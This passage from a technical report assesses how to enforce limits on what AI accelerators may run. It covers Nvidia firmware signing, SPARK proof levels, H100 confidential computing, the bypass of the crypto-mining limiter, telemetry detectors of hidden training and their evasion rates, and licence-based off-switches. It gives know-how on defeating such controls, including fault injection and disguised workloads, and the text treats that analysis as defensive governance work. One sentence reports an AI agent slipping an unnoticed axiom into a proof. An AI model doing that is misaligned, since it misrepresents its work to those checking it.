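The driver supplies the public key together with the signature, so the FSP must have some way of recognising Nvidia's key, such as a fingerprint of it fixed in the chip. Otherwise the owner could get around a restriction by signing altered firmware and sending a matching key. The documentation doesn't describe this step, but Gu and colleagues report that the FSP validates Nvidia's signature on the images. On some boards, a separate security chip also checks the FSP's firmware.

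Not all GPUs check the signature on their firmware. According to *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025), Arm's Mali GPUs load their control firmware without a signature check, which lets anyone who controls the operating system replace it.

The owner still has some choice over which signed firmware runs. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia usually bundles the GSP's firmware with its driver, so whoever installs the driver also picks the firmware version. If Nvidia added a restriction in an update, an owner could keep the old driver. Rollback protection would block the old firmware only after the owner had accepted an update that raised the minimum version.

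The FSP also gives access to settings that survive a restart, which Nvidia calls knobs. They control features such as error correction in memory, confidential computing and the high-speed links between GPUs. Host software can read and change these settings through the FSP without a firmware update. A limit on how many GPUs may work together could be another such setting, but the FSP would have to reject any change not signed by an authority.

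### What a SPARK contract can prove

SPARK is a subset of the programming language Ada, designed so that software can automatically prove properties of programs written in it. Programmers attach a contract to each procedure, much as the Amazon team did for the Isolation Engine. They write the precondition as `Pre` and the postcondition as `Post`, as in IEEE SecDev's *SPARK Tutorial Slides* (2019). A tool called GNATprove turns the code and contracts into logical formulas and passes them to automatic provers.

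The toy meter could look like this in SPARK.

```
procedure Charge
  (Used     : in out Natural;
   Cost     : in     Natural;
   Approved : out    Boolean)
with
  Pre  => Used <= Budget,
  Post => Used <= Budget and
          (if Approved then Used - Used'Old = Cost
                       else Used = Used'Old)
is
begin
   Approved := Cost <= Budget - Used;
   if Approved then
      Used := Used + Cost;
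   end if;
end Charge;
```

`Natural` is Ada's type for whole numbers from zero up to a fixed maximum, and `Used'Old` is the value of `Used` before the call. The postcondition requires that the count never exceeds the budget, that an approved job adds its full amount to the count, and that a refused job adds nothing.

AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice* distinguishes five levels of assurance. The lowest two establish that the program is valid SPARK and that it sets its variables before using them. The differences between the other three (silver, gold and platinum) matter for a restriction on what a chip may run.

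At the silver level, GNATprove proves that the program has no runtime errors, such as overflows or writes past the end of an array. If the programmer had written `Used + Cost <= Budget`, it would report that the sum might overflow. But silver doesn't require a postcondition, and without one the programmer could replace the body with `Approved := True` and still pass, even though the meter would then approve every job.

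The gold level adds proofs that the code conforms to a specification of key integrity properties, such as the postcondition above. A meter that approves everything now fails verification because it doesn't count approved jobs toward `Used`, but one that refuses everything still passes.

Platinum means full functional correctness, where the contract captures all the requirements. For the meter, adding `Approved = (Cost <= Budget - Used'Old)` to the postcondition would specify the value of `Approved` for every possible input.

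An execution restriction needs only gold-level verification, since a chip that refuses too many jobs doesn't break the rule. The chip's buyers would want platinum, because they would bear the loss whenever the meter wrongly refused a job. Silver, the level Nvidia's managers talk about most, is not enough for either purpose.

A SPARK proof is also easier to produce than seL4's, partly because it relies on trusting more tools. The proof covers only the source code, so the compiler is part of the trusted computing base, as are GNATprove and its provers.

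### Which firmware reaches which level

Nvidia started with a trial in the last quarter of 2018. In three months, a small team converted nearly all the code of two programs from C to SPARK. One of the programs was a root of trust, code that the security of several other processors depends on. The other resized protected regions of memory. Nvidia had five developers trained in SPARK at the end of the trial and more than fifty by the second quarter of 2022.

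The table combines what AdaCore and Nvidia's engineers have reported about particular components.

| Component | Strongest reported result |
|---|---|
| Firmware for secure boot, updates, recovery and attestation | No runtime errors |
| Root-of-trust applications | Conformance to a specification |
| Critical parts of an embedded operating system | Same behaviour as a model of the code |
| GSP-RM, the resource manager | None reported |

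The third row comes from Cameron Buschardt, an Nvidia engineer responsible for the operating system's architecture, and is the closest to full functional correctness. But AdaCore refers to verified "components" of an isolation kernel, not a verified kernel. Security Point Break reports that Nvidia wrote both the read-only boot code and the separation kernel in SPARK, but SPARK code can be at any of the five levels, so this doesn't show what Nvidia proved about them. AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025), which covers a more recent talk by the same engineers, mentions only the absence of runtime errors, and only in "selected modules".

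GSP-RM matters because it runs on the processor with full access to the GPU. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command in the interface between GSP-RM and the driver, so a full specification would be very large. Nvidia would do better to move the restriction into a separate partition and verify that partition and the separation kernel.

Reports of the extra work SPARK requires are encouraging, but the amount depends on the level of proof. James Xu, who manages GPU software security at Nvidia, had expected SPARK to take twice as long as C, but he called its effect on schedules "a minor annoyance" when his group used it for small, isolated pieces of code. Buschardt, who wanted deeper proofs, described his first attempts at non-trivial algorithms as "disastrous", though he later became an enthusiast. He found that the compiled code was almost identical to what he got from C and ran just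 as fast.

Xu estimates that about 70% of common vulnerabilities can't occur in SPARK. The remaining 30% may matter more for limits on what a chip may run. For example, a logic error can make a licence checker accept an expired licence without causing any runtime error.

Memory errors still turn up in Nvidia's security firmware. Nvidia's *CVE-2025-33190* (2025) records an out-of-bounds write in firmware of the DGX Spark, a small computer unrelated to the SPARK language. An attacker might be able to use the bug to run code. Since a silver-level SPARK proof rules out this kind of bug, the record suggests that the proofs don't cover some sensitive firmware. It doesn't show that a SPARK proof failed, because it doesn't give the firmware's programming language.

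### Calls to unproved code

Nvidia could adopt SPARK gradually because SPARK code can call C and assembly. At such a call, GNATprove proves the precondition but has to assume the postcondition. AdaCore explains that engineers must test the postcondition, because nothing guarantees that the foreign code satisfies it.

`Charge` could get the value of `Used` from a C function that reads the chip's permanent memory. The contract on that function can specify that it returns the last saved value, even if the function actually returns zero whenever a read fails. An owner who can make reads fail would then get a fresh budget each time, and `Charge` would still satisfy its own contract on every call.

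A bug in the C code could also overwrite `Used` directly if both were in the same partition, because SPARK prevents stray writes only in the code it covers. Putting the C code in another partition prevents this as long as the separation kernel works, so a proof about the kernel would be more valuable than a proof about any single application.

Developers can also exempt code from proof. AdaCore warns that the guarantees of silver and higher levels don't cover a procedure marked to skip proof. Nvidia's *Terminology*, part of its published process for using SPARK in safety-related software, lets developers suppress some of the tools' warnings if they write down a justification. To compensate, Nvidia's *Software Unit Verification Checklists* adds questions for human reviewers to answer about any unit that turns SPARK off or skips proof for some of its code.

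Even at the platinum level, reviewers using the checklists must judge by hand whether the requirements are correct and complete. They must also confirm that developers have turned every relevant constraint from the hardware's specification into a requirement. An outside inspector would want the proofs and the completed checklists, and above all the list of suppressed warnings and skipped procedures. In work on xv6, a similar list of assumptions exposed an axiom that an AI agent had added unnoticed.

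### The 2021 red-team exercise

Nvidia had its SPARK firmware tested in a red-team exercise, an authorised attack to find weaknesses. *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* (Moy, 2021) recounts a talk at the DEF CON security conference in which Adam Zabrocki and Alexander Matrosov described the exercise. They set out to attack the firmware but found a flaw in the definition of the RISC-V instruction set, which they then exploited on an Nvidia chip using fault injection.

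Moy, who works for AdaCore, regards the outcome as a success for SPARK because the attackers had to look for weaknesses outside the software. That is a fair reading, though it rests on a single exercise. For someone who wants to restrict a chip's owner, it matters more that the attack worked, because the owner doesn't care which layer fails.

A proof about SPARK code assumes that the processor will carry out the compiled instructions as the programmers expect. In the exercise, the real processor behaved differently, partly because of a flaw in its definition and partly because the attackers disturbed it. This did not contradict the theorem, which was about an idealised machine.

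Several kinds of proof can miss a flaw in an instruction set definition. SPARK's proofs cover only source code, so they don't use the definition. A proof that a circuit follows the definition wouldn't expose the flaw by itself either, since a chip that follows a flawed definition perfectly has the same flaw. The xv6 project had a better chance of catching such flaws because its proof covered machine code and used the official definition. Work on that proof revealed an error in the rules for page tables.

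No proof about software can rule out fault injection. Moy lists other things that GNATprove doesn't check, including whether a program runs out of memory, meets its deadlines or can withstand cosmic rays. Cosmic rays are the closest of these to fault injection, since they also flip bits that the program never changed. But they strike at random, while an attacker can choose when to inject a fault and try again after each failure.

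Even an unreliable attack is worthwhile if the chip's owner can keep repeating it. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeded and the owner could make one attempt a second, the average wait would be under three hours. A chip that locked itself for an hour after every ten failures would extend that to about six weeks, provided it could detect failures and the owner couldn't disable the lock.

Dedicated defences against fault injection can help, but they don't guarantee security. The RP2350 microcontroller has hardware designed to resist such attacks, yet researchers found five ways to break its secure boot, according to a paper listed in USENIX's *WOOT '25 Technical Sessions* (2025). An Nvidia GPU is a very different chip, so the same attacks may not work on it, but the result makes it hard to justify a proof that assumes the defences work.

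Fault injection does more damage if one successful attack helps with the next chip. Repeating the attack on every GPU in a cluster of 10,000, and perhaps at every restart, would be very laborious, but an owner who can extract a secret shared by all the chips has to succeed only once. Designers should therefore give each chip its own keys. Nvidia does this for attestation by burning a unique identity key into each GPU at the factory. Someone who extracted one key could impersonate that GPU, but a verifier would become suspicious if 10,000 chips all reported the same identity.

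### Confidential computing and the trusted customer

Confidential computing, which arrived with Hopper, is the closest thing to an execution restriction that Nvidia ships in its data-centre GPUs. It combines secure boot, attestation and a firewall around the chip's memory and control registers. Gu and colleagues studied it on an H100.

Under the threat model, the attacker may control the host's operating system and hypervisor, tamper with traffic to the GPU, try to install other firmware, and unplug the GPU and plug it back in. An execution restriction has to withstand all of these attacks too.

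The threat model excludes attacks on availability, because whoever controls the host can always stop the work. This exclusion is harmless for a restriction, since an owner who stops the GPU only loses computing time. The threat model also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its wiring. Gu and colleagues point out that such attacks are difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That may be enough to protect a cloud customer, but an owner with thousands of GPUs can sacrifice some.

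The model also trusts the customer's virtual machine, which has full privileges to configure the GPU, whereas an execution restriction may have to stop the customer. In confidential mode, a security processor called SEC2 checks signatures on some of the commands that the driver sends to the GPU, but the signing keys come from a session between the GPU and the customer's virtual machine. A valid signature therefore shows that the command came unaltered from the customer, but not that anyone else has approved the work.

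For the driver's memory operations, SEC2 verifies only the commands that set up 16 pairs of launch channels. After that, the copy engines decrypt and launch the work themselves. A restriction implemented only in SEC2's firmware would therefore not cover most of these operations, although it could block the creation of the channels.

### A record of the firmware

The H100's attestation report contains fingerprints of firmware and configuration, and lists the versions of the driver and the card's BIOS. The GPU signs the report with an attestation key, which it derives from measurements of specific firmware and a secret in its fuses. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from that key back to Nvidia's root certificate, checks through one Nvidia service whether any have been revoked, and gets the expected fingerprints from another.

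If everything matches, the user can put the GPU into its ready state. Like other attestation, this records what the chip has loaded but doesn't forbid anything else. It also doesn't cover models loaded later. The owner can switch confidential mode off at the next reset and keep using the GPU. To make this a restriction, Nvidia would have to make the mode compulsory, add a rule about workloads, and let someone other than the user decide whether the GPU becomes ready.

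The firewall is the part that would carry over best, because a restriction needs something like it to keep the owner's software away from the controls, and Nvidia has already built it. Without confidential mode, an administrator on the host can freely read and change the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues measured the firewall's effect by reading the whole 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. The share of reads that returned a non-zero value was 7.94% in normal mode and 0.02% in confidential mode, where nearly all the rest returned zero.

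The driver encrypts the content of the commands it sends to the GSP, but leaves their positions in the queue unprotected in shared memory. Gu and colleagues concluded that an attacker on the host could reorder, repeat or omit commands. Omission is the most worrying for a restriction on what the chip may run, because the owner could discard a message that a licence had expired. A hardware timer on the licence would avoid this.

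### What outsiders can't check

In confidential mode, 0.02% of reads returned a value, and these came from 1,042 locations. Nvidia doesn't publish what most of its control registers do, so Gu and colleagues couldn't tell whether leaving these locations exposed was dangerous, and they asked the company to explain. A proof that nobody can get around a restriction would have to account for every one of these locations, including what happens when someone writes to it. The scan didn't test writes.

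Basic facts about the design are also uncertain. In a 2023 talk, Nvidia assigned attestation to the FSP, but the company's patents assign it to SEC2. Gu and colleagues think the job probably moved from one to the other as the design changed. They consider the difference unimportant for security, because the customer has to trust both processors anyway, but it matters for verification, because the verifier has to know which processor's firmware to check. The Linux kernel documentation expands the abbreviation FMC as "Falcon Microcontroller", while the study expands it as "First Mutable Code".

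The researchers had to work much of this out indirectly, by modifying Nvidia's open-source drivers and watching what passed between them and the GPU. Ordinary CUDA programs, including AI models, use a closed runtime and a closed user-mode driver, so the researchers could only make an informed guess about how that work reaches the GPU. The Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, which covers firmware checks on the older Ampere chips, also relies on public drivers and documents.

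Outsiders can still find flaws this way, and the study found several. But they can't prove there are none, because that requires a complete model of the hardware, and without documentation they wouldn't know which details of a model to test.

Nvidia could solve much of this by publishing its files or showing them to inspectors in confidence. SPARK would make the inspectors' work easier because its proofs are automatic, and an inspector with the source code and the tools could rerun them. The inspector would then compile the code, check that the result is identical to the firmware Nvidia signed, and look for its fingerprint in a chip's attestation report. The inspector would still need the hardware documentation to judge whether the proofs' assumptions are true.

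Nvidia's control of the signing keys is a separate problem. A restriction needs that control, because it stops owners from installing firmware without the restriction. But Nvidia, or a government able to compel it, could also sign a version that lifts the restriction on every chip that accepts the update. Attestation would offer little protection, since Nvidia also issues the certificates and publishes the fingerprints that count as correct. And if an outside group wrote and verified better firmware, the chips would not run it without Nvidia's signature.

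A future chip could require two signatures on its firmware, one from Nvidia and one from an inspectorate, with both public keys fixed in read-only memory. Neither Nvidia nor the inspectorate could then change the restriction alone. Under an agreement between rival states, each state might want its own key, but either could then block an urgent security fix.

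## NVIDIA's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

In February 2021 Nvidia announced a consumer graphics card that would slow down when used to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. The limiter is a rare example of a restriction on what a chip may run that was sold in a commercial product. It targeted one kind of workload, and owners had an obvious reason to defeat it.

Mining Ethereum meant searching for an input whose hash, a short fingerprint computed by a fixed algorithm, fell below a target. Miners could only try one input after another, so their income depended on the number of tries per second, called the hash rate. A good GPU could make tens of millions of tries per second, written as tens of megahashes per second (MH/s). Miners were buying cards faster than Nvidia could make them. In Nvidia's announcement, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) explained that the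 company wanted its new card, the RTX 3060, to reach gamers. Miners could buy a separate line of cards without display outputs. In the AnandTech article *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, Smith (2021) pointed to a commercial motive as well. After the previous mining boom, miners had sold their used gaming cards and left Nvidia with a glut.

According to Wuebbling, the card's driver detected "specific attributes" of Ethereum's algorithm and cut the hash rate by about half. Nvidia told the press that users couldn't remove the limiter from the driver. TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* quotes Nvidia spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo describing a "secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS (firmware)". In practice, the card checked Nvidia's signatures on its firmware and driver.

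### From half speed to full speed

Rumours that someone had cracked the limiter appeared within weeks, but The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* found no miner or pool operator who had seen a working crack.

Nvidia itself caused the limiter's first real failure. In March 2021 it gave developers and Windows testers a driver, version 470.05, that let the RTX 3060 mine at full speed in some configurations. Del Rizzo told TechRadar (*Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*) that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". Nvidia withdrew it, but people already had copies. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explains that cards accepted the driver because it was a genuine signed release, and that it had no expiry date. The damage was limited because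 the driver ran only on Windows, while large mining operations preferred Linux, and because some other checks still worked, including one on the width of the card's connection to the computer.

Nvidia's remedy applied only to new cards. *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reported that from mid-May 2021, newly made RTX 3060s required driver 466.27 or newer. Nvidia then added the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, labelled "Lite Hash Rate". *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* (Wuebbling) confirmed that cards people had already bought would keep their full speed.

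Mining software gradually recovered the lost speed. Software from NiceHash, a mining company, reached 70% of full performance in August 2021 (TechPowerUp, *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*). On 7 May 2022 (The Block, *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround*, 2022), the company announced a full bypass for all but two of the limited models. An independent test on an RTX 3080 Ti measured 117 MH/s, up from 85–88 MH/s (PC Gamer, *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*). The two remaining models soon reached 90% (Tom's Hardware, *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*).

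Later that month, a new driver restored the limit, holding an RTX 3060 to 25 MH/s instead of 46. Owners could keep the old driver, however, as Murtaza noted in *Nvidia's latest Game Ready 512.95 driver restores LHR crypto mining limiter* (2022). Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022. Nvidia removed the limiter from its drivers the next month without mentioning the change in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022).

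The limiter partly worked. On most of the later cards, it reduced mining speed by a quarter or more for about a year. That may have been worthwhile for a company trying to steer miners towards other products. But Smith put the profit from an unrestricted RTX 3060 at only about $5 a day, and the owner of a cluster of AI accelerators would have far more to gain from a bypass.

### A signed driver without the rule

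The second of the four claims that a convincing guarantee needs is that the code obeys the rule, and the March driver did not. Firmware could fail in the same way. A proof about February's driver would not have prevented the failure, because the card also accepted the March driver, which the proof didn't cover.

Nvidia needed a theorem that a card would mine Ethereum at no more than half speed with any driver it would accept. There are two plausible ways to make that true.

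One option is to control the signing key. A signing server could refuse to sign any release unless a proof checker had accepted a proof about that exact file. Engineers would need unrestricted builds for testing, so those builds would need a separate key that only development cards accept. This would probably have stopped the March mistake, but it wouldn't stop a company that decided to change the server.

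The other option is to enforce the limit below the driver, so that even a driver written by the owner can't lift it. That could work for a limit on total computation, but the mining limiter relied on the driver to detect mining.

Neither approach helps with a bad release that cards already accept. Cards need rollback protection to reject such a release, and a rule based on Nvidia's version numbers could easily be wrong. Nvidia develops its drivers in parallel branches, so 466.27 was newer than the faulty 470.05 despite its lower number. A rule to accept any driver numbered 466.27 or higher would have let the faulty driver through, even if the firmware enforcing it had been verified. A separate security version number, like the one in the CHIPS Alliance specification, avoids the problem. Smith guessed that Nvidia burned fuses in the new chips so that they would reject older firmware, which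 let the newer firmware reject older drivers.

### A detector that had to guess

NiceHash's later bypass is harder to classify because Nvidia shared few technical details of the limiter. Outsiders can't be sure whether the software avoided detection or interfered with the slowdown that detection triggers.

If a bypass of the limiter interfered with the slowdown, a proof could have helped. It would show that once the detector reports mining, no program can raise the card's speed until the detector withdraws the report. The seL4 team has proved integrity properties of this kind, and the hardware involved could be small. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes four controls that restrict resources such as cache and memory bandwidth. They can cut AI performance by up to 80% and need fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. A proof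 about circuits of that size looks feasible, but something else would still have to decide when to apply the controls.

If the software avoided detection, the problem was with the first claim, that someone can write the rule precisely. There were two candidate rules.

1. If a program shows pattern P, the card runs it at half speed.
2. No program mines Ethereum at more than half speed.

Engineers could prove that a driver follows the first rule, because P is whatever the detector looks for. But the first rule implies the second only if every program that mines quickly shows P. If someone disguises a mining program so that it runs quickly without showing P, that condition is false, and no proof about the driver can establish it.

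There is also a general obstacle. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in the 1950s that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it computes a given function. A practical detector therefore has to accept some mistakes. A false positive is permitted work that the detector flags, and a false negative is forbidden work that it misses. A detector that flagged everything would have no false negatives, but nobody would buy the card. (An allowlist refuses whatever it doesn't recognise, which also avoids having to recognise every forbidden program.)

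Nvidia's detector did well at avoiding false positives. On the RTX 3060, Smith had not seen it slow down anything but mining. It was less successful at catching all mining, since several currencies other than Ethereum ran at full speed. It did slow Ethereum Classic, an older offshoot with a nearly identical algorithm. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) measured an RTX 3080 Ti mining that currency at 75 MH/s with the limiter and 103 MH/s after Nvidia removed it. The detector evidently responded to the algorithm, regardless of what the owner was using it for.

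Nvidia also tried to infer a card's purpose from its surroundings. Smith reports that the checks included whether the card lacked a monitor and whether it had a narrow connection to the computer, both typical of mining machines. These clues are reasonable, but they are even less directly related to the rule Nvidia wanted to enforce.

### Why a forbidden model is harder to recognise

Ethereum mining was close to an ideal target for a detector. Smith describes it as limited by memory bandwidth and made up almost entirely of reads from random addresses, unlike games and most other computation. Miners could change how the GPU carried out the algorithm but not the algorithm itself, because the network would have rejected the results.

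An AI developer has much more freedom than a miner, because no network rejects the results if the developer changes the computation. Someone running a forbidden language model can change its numerical precision, remove layers or train it a little further, and the model may be just as useful afterwards.

Language models also resemble one another. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that matrix multiplication accounts for more than 90% of language models' floating-point operations. An approved model and a copy retrained to help with cyberattacks have the same layers and the same number of weights, so the GPU does almost the same operations in the same order for both. A detector that measures only timing, memory use or power has very little information to distinguish them. It is more likely to detect violations of a rule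 about the kind of work, such as one that allows running models but forbids training them.

### Timing and memory as evidence

Monfared and colleagues studied what an outsider could learn about a GPU without trusting its firmware or its host computer. They sent the GPU puzzles and timed its answers, which should take longer if the GPU is busy with other work.

Researchers tested four kinds of puzzle on two Nvidia GPUs, the T4 and the H100. One was a search for a suitable hash, much like mining. Another was a long chain of calculations in which each step depends on the last, and a third multiplied large matrices to put load on the same circuits that AI models use. All three slowed down when a language model was running on the same GPU, and larger models generally caused longer delays.

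The fourth puzzle tested memory. The researchers filled 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, asked for a hash that depended on it. When the data was in the host computer's memory instead, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. With a 72-billion-parameter model running, some of the data no longer fit on the GPU, and the delay revealed this. An owner could pass the test by leaving the data in place, but the model would run more slowly.

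The results are good evidence that large workloads leave traces that are hard to hide. But the tests show only that a GPU is busy or its memory is full, so an approved model with 72 billion parameters would cause the same delay as a forbidden one. The researchers set no thresholds for raising an alarm and did not measure false positive or false negative rates. The first three puzzles also use a lot of power and slow legitimate work. The memory test uses little power but occupies much of the GPU's memory.

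### Telling training from other work

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) measured error rates for the easier task of detecting whether a GPU is training a model. They recorded nine of the GPU's built-in readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second for 162 workloads on nine GPU models. They counted cryptocurrency mining as a permitted workload. Their classifier caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work.

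Even at those rates, most alarms could be false, because hidden training may be rare. If inspectors checked 100,000 accelerators once each and 100 of them were secretly training a model, the classifier would catch about 99 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 3,060 others, so roughly 97% of the alarms would be false. Inspectors could investigate further, but an automatic limiter would slow down some 3,060 lawful jobs. Repeating the check might not help much, since a job that looks like training once will probably look like it again.

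The classifier does worse against disguises. It averaged 95.2% against types of disguise missing from its training data, but only between 43% and 87% when the evader had studied an earlier version of it. Rahman and Tajdari still think defenders have the advantage, because training takes about three times as much computation as running a model on the same amount of text, so hiding it means training more slowly. The argument is convincing for training, but it doesn't help to distinguish two models of the same size.

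All these results assume that the owner cannot forge the readings, alter them on the way to the inspector or replace the monitoring software. Firmware verification could help by proving that every signed report contains the values the sensors produced. This would make the classifier's input trustworthy, but it would not improve the classifier's accuracy on genuine readings.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) avoids the need to trust the firmware by using a current probe clamped around the power cables of an H200 GPU. From five-second recordings, a classifier distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models it hadn't seen. The tested methods of disguising workloads cut training speed by 28% to 69%. An inspector would need physical access to install the probe and would have to stop the owner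 from tampering with it.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe, but to check whether a GPU was running the work its owner had declared. The detector learns what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the recordings of hidden training and only 0.6% of those in which the GPU was generating text as declared. By contrast, one of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers wrongly labelled the declared work as training every time when that work was reading prompts.

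This method needs genuine examples of permitted work, though none of forbidden work. When Kimpson added 18 recordings of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the detector caught none of the best-hidden training, and there was no increase in false alarms to reveal the problem. The experiment also used only one GPU and one small model, whereas a large company might have to declare hundreds of workloads.

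An alarm from Kimpson's detector means only that the chip was doing undeclared work, which might be training or something harmless. The lack of an alarm is weak evidence about which model is running. If an owner declared an approved model and then loaded forbidden weights into the same architecture, the current would probably look much the same.

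## Licences that a chip needs in order to run

Under offline licensing, an accelerator stops working unless its owner keeps supplying it with signed permits from a regulator. The owner can copy the permits onto the chip as files, so it needs no internet connection. The chip only checks whether it has permission to compute, whereas Nvidia's mining limiter had to infer what a program was doing. Two US think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security, published the idea in January 2024. The researcher James Petrie then designed two versions, one in firmware and one in dedicated circuits.

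### A meter in firmware

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) kept the firmware version simple so that manufacturers could deploy it within a year, if possible on chips they had already sold. Each licence is a small file containing an allowance in clock cycles, the identity of one chip and a serial number, all signed by the regulator. His example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. He chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long a chip is in use.

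The chip handles a licence as follows.

1. After secure boot, the firmware looks in permanent memory for an unused licence. It accepts one only if the licence names this chip, the serial number is higher than any used before, the allowance is reasonable, and the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
2. If it finds none, the chip asks for one and refuses to compute.
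3. If it finds one, it records the serial number and then adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and goes back to looking for a licence.

The design needs firmware verification, rollback protection, and permanent memory that the owner can't rewrite, where the chip records which licences it has used. Petrie argues that the H100 probably has all three, because Nvidia advertises the first two in its product brief and rollback protection needs such memory. Owners of chips already in use would also have to install the update, which Petrie suggests making a legal duty, or a condition of the warranty or of future purchases.

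Memory may be the tightest constraint. If the chip kept its record in ordinary flash memory, the owner could copy the contents before using a licence and write them back afterwards. Signing the record wouldn't help, because the old record's signature would still be valid. Fuses solve this, but Petrie guesses that a chip has only tens or hundreds of them to spare. At one fuse per weekly licence, 100 fuses would last less than two years. Longer licences would make the fuses last longer, but would also let a smuggled chip keep running for longer. The firmware should also read the record back before it grants the allowance, since an owner who made the write fail could otherwise use the same licence repeatedly.

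An owner can also save up licences and keep computing after the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie proposes requiring each chip to attest that it has used its old licences before the regulator grants more.

He estimated that a manufacturer could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, partly because, unlike the mining limiter, a meter doesn't have to distinguish between workloads.

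### Thousands of security blocks

In the firmware design, an attacker who defeats one check can run the whole chip without a licence. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes placing thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each accelerator. Each block checks its own licences and controls a small but necessary piece of the chip's work, so an attacker can't simply remove it. For example, a block might contain the switch that sends a packet of data left or right according to the first bit of its address.

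A block first generates a nonce, a random number used only once. Ordinary circuitry on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks, and the owner sends them to the licensing authority. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for each nonce. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuit and adds the licensed amount to its allowance. Each operation uses up one unit, and the block stops performing operations when none are left. The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power.

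Petrie calls this a deadman's switch. A regulator has no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded room, but it can decline to send the next licence. Nonces remove the need for a permanent record of used licences. An owner can't stockpile licences for future nonces, because the block hasn't generated those nonces yet. But the owner could load several licences in a row and build up a large allowance, so the authority has to limit how much it grants each block.

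The circuits would be small. A compact circuit for ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm, takes about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would then need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The rounding leaves only about 1,000 gates per block for the nonce, the counter and everything else, which is tight, but blocks twice as large would still need only 1% of the transistors.

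One of the paper's other calculations contains an error. An owner could reuse an old licence if a block happened to generate the same nonce again, so a footnote estimates how many licences would exist. It gives a total of 36 trillion, based on 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips, and two licences a day for five years. Those figures multiply to 3.65 trillion, and a total of 36 trillion would require about 10,000 blocks per chip.

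The conclusion holds either way. There are 2¹²⁸ possible nonces, so the chance that a new one matches any of 36 trillion old ones is about 10⁻²⁵. An owner could draw more nonces by restarting the chips repeatedly, but even if every block on a million chips, with 10,000 blocks per chip, drew a new nonce every second for five years, the chance of any match would be about one in six million.

The paper's estimate that a chip would have to send out about 10 kB of nonces also fits 1,000 blocks better than 10,000, which would need 160 kB. The amount matters to owners who keep their data centres disconnected from the internet, because someone could hide stolen data in the nonces, which are supposed to look random.

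### The allowance proof

The rule inside each block is short enough to prove by hand.

```
at power-on:
    left = 0
    nonce = new random number

on receiving a licence worth g:
    if the licence is valid for nonce:
        left = left + g
        nonce = new random number

on a request for an operation:
    if left > 0:
        left = left - 1
        do the operation
    else:
        refuse
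```

Let D be the number of operations the block has done since power-on, L the number it may still do, and G the total number allowed by the licences it has accepted. The invariant is that D + L = G and L is never negative.

At power-on all three numbers are zero, so the invariant holds. Accepting a licence adds g to both L and G, which keeps the two sides equal. Doing an operation adds 1 to D and takes 1 from L, so their sum stays the same, and the test `left > 0` keeps L from falling below zero. Refusing an operation or a licence changes nothing. By induction, the invariant holds after any sequence of events. Since L is at least zero, D is at most G, so the block never does more operations than its licences granted.

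A proof that covers the chip's whole life needs a slightly weaker invariant. When the power fails, L drops to zero while D and G stay the same, so the equation becomes false. But D + L ≤ G remains true, which is enough to show that D never exceeds G. The toy meter gave the owner a fresh budget at every restart because it counted up from zero, whereas this block counts down to zero, so an owner who restarts it loses any unused allowance. If a huge licence made `left` wrap around to a small number, the owner would also lose allowance, and the limit would still hold.

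A circuit can contain mistakes that are hard to see in the listing. Suppose a licence and a request for an operation arrive on the same clock tick. The new allowance should be L + g − 1. If the designer gave the licence priority and forgot the subtraction, the owner would get one extra operation per licence. That gain is trivial, but the proof would fail and expose the mistake.

A proof about the real block looks feasible, since the block is smaller than the processor in the verified signing devices. The proof would have to cover the signature check, which is by far the largest part. Buyers would also want a proof that the block always works when it has a valid licence.

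### From accepted licences to issued ones

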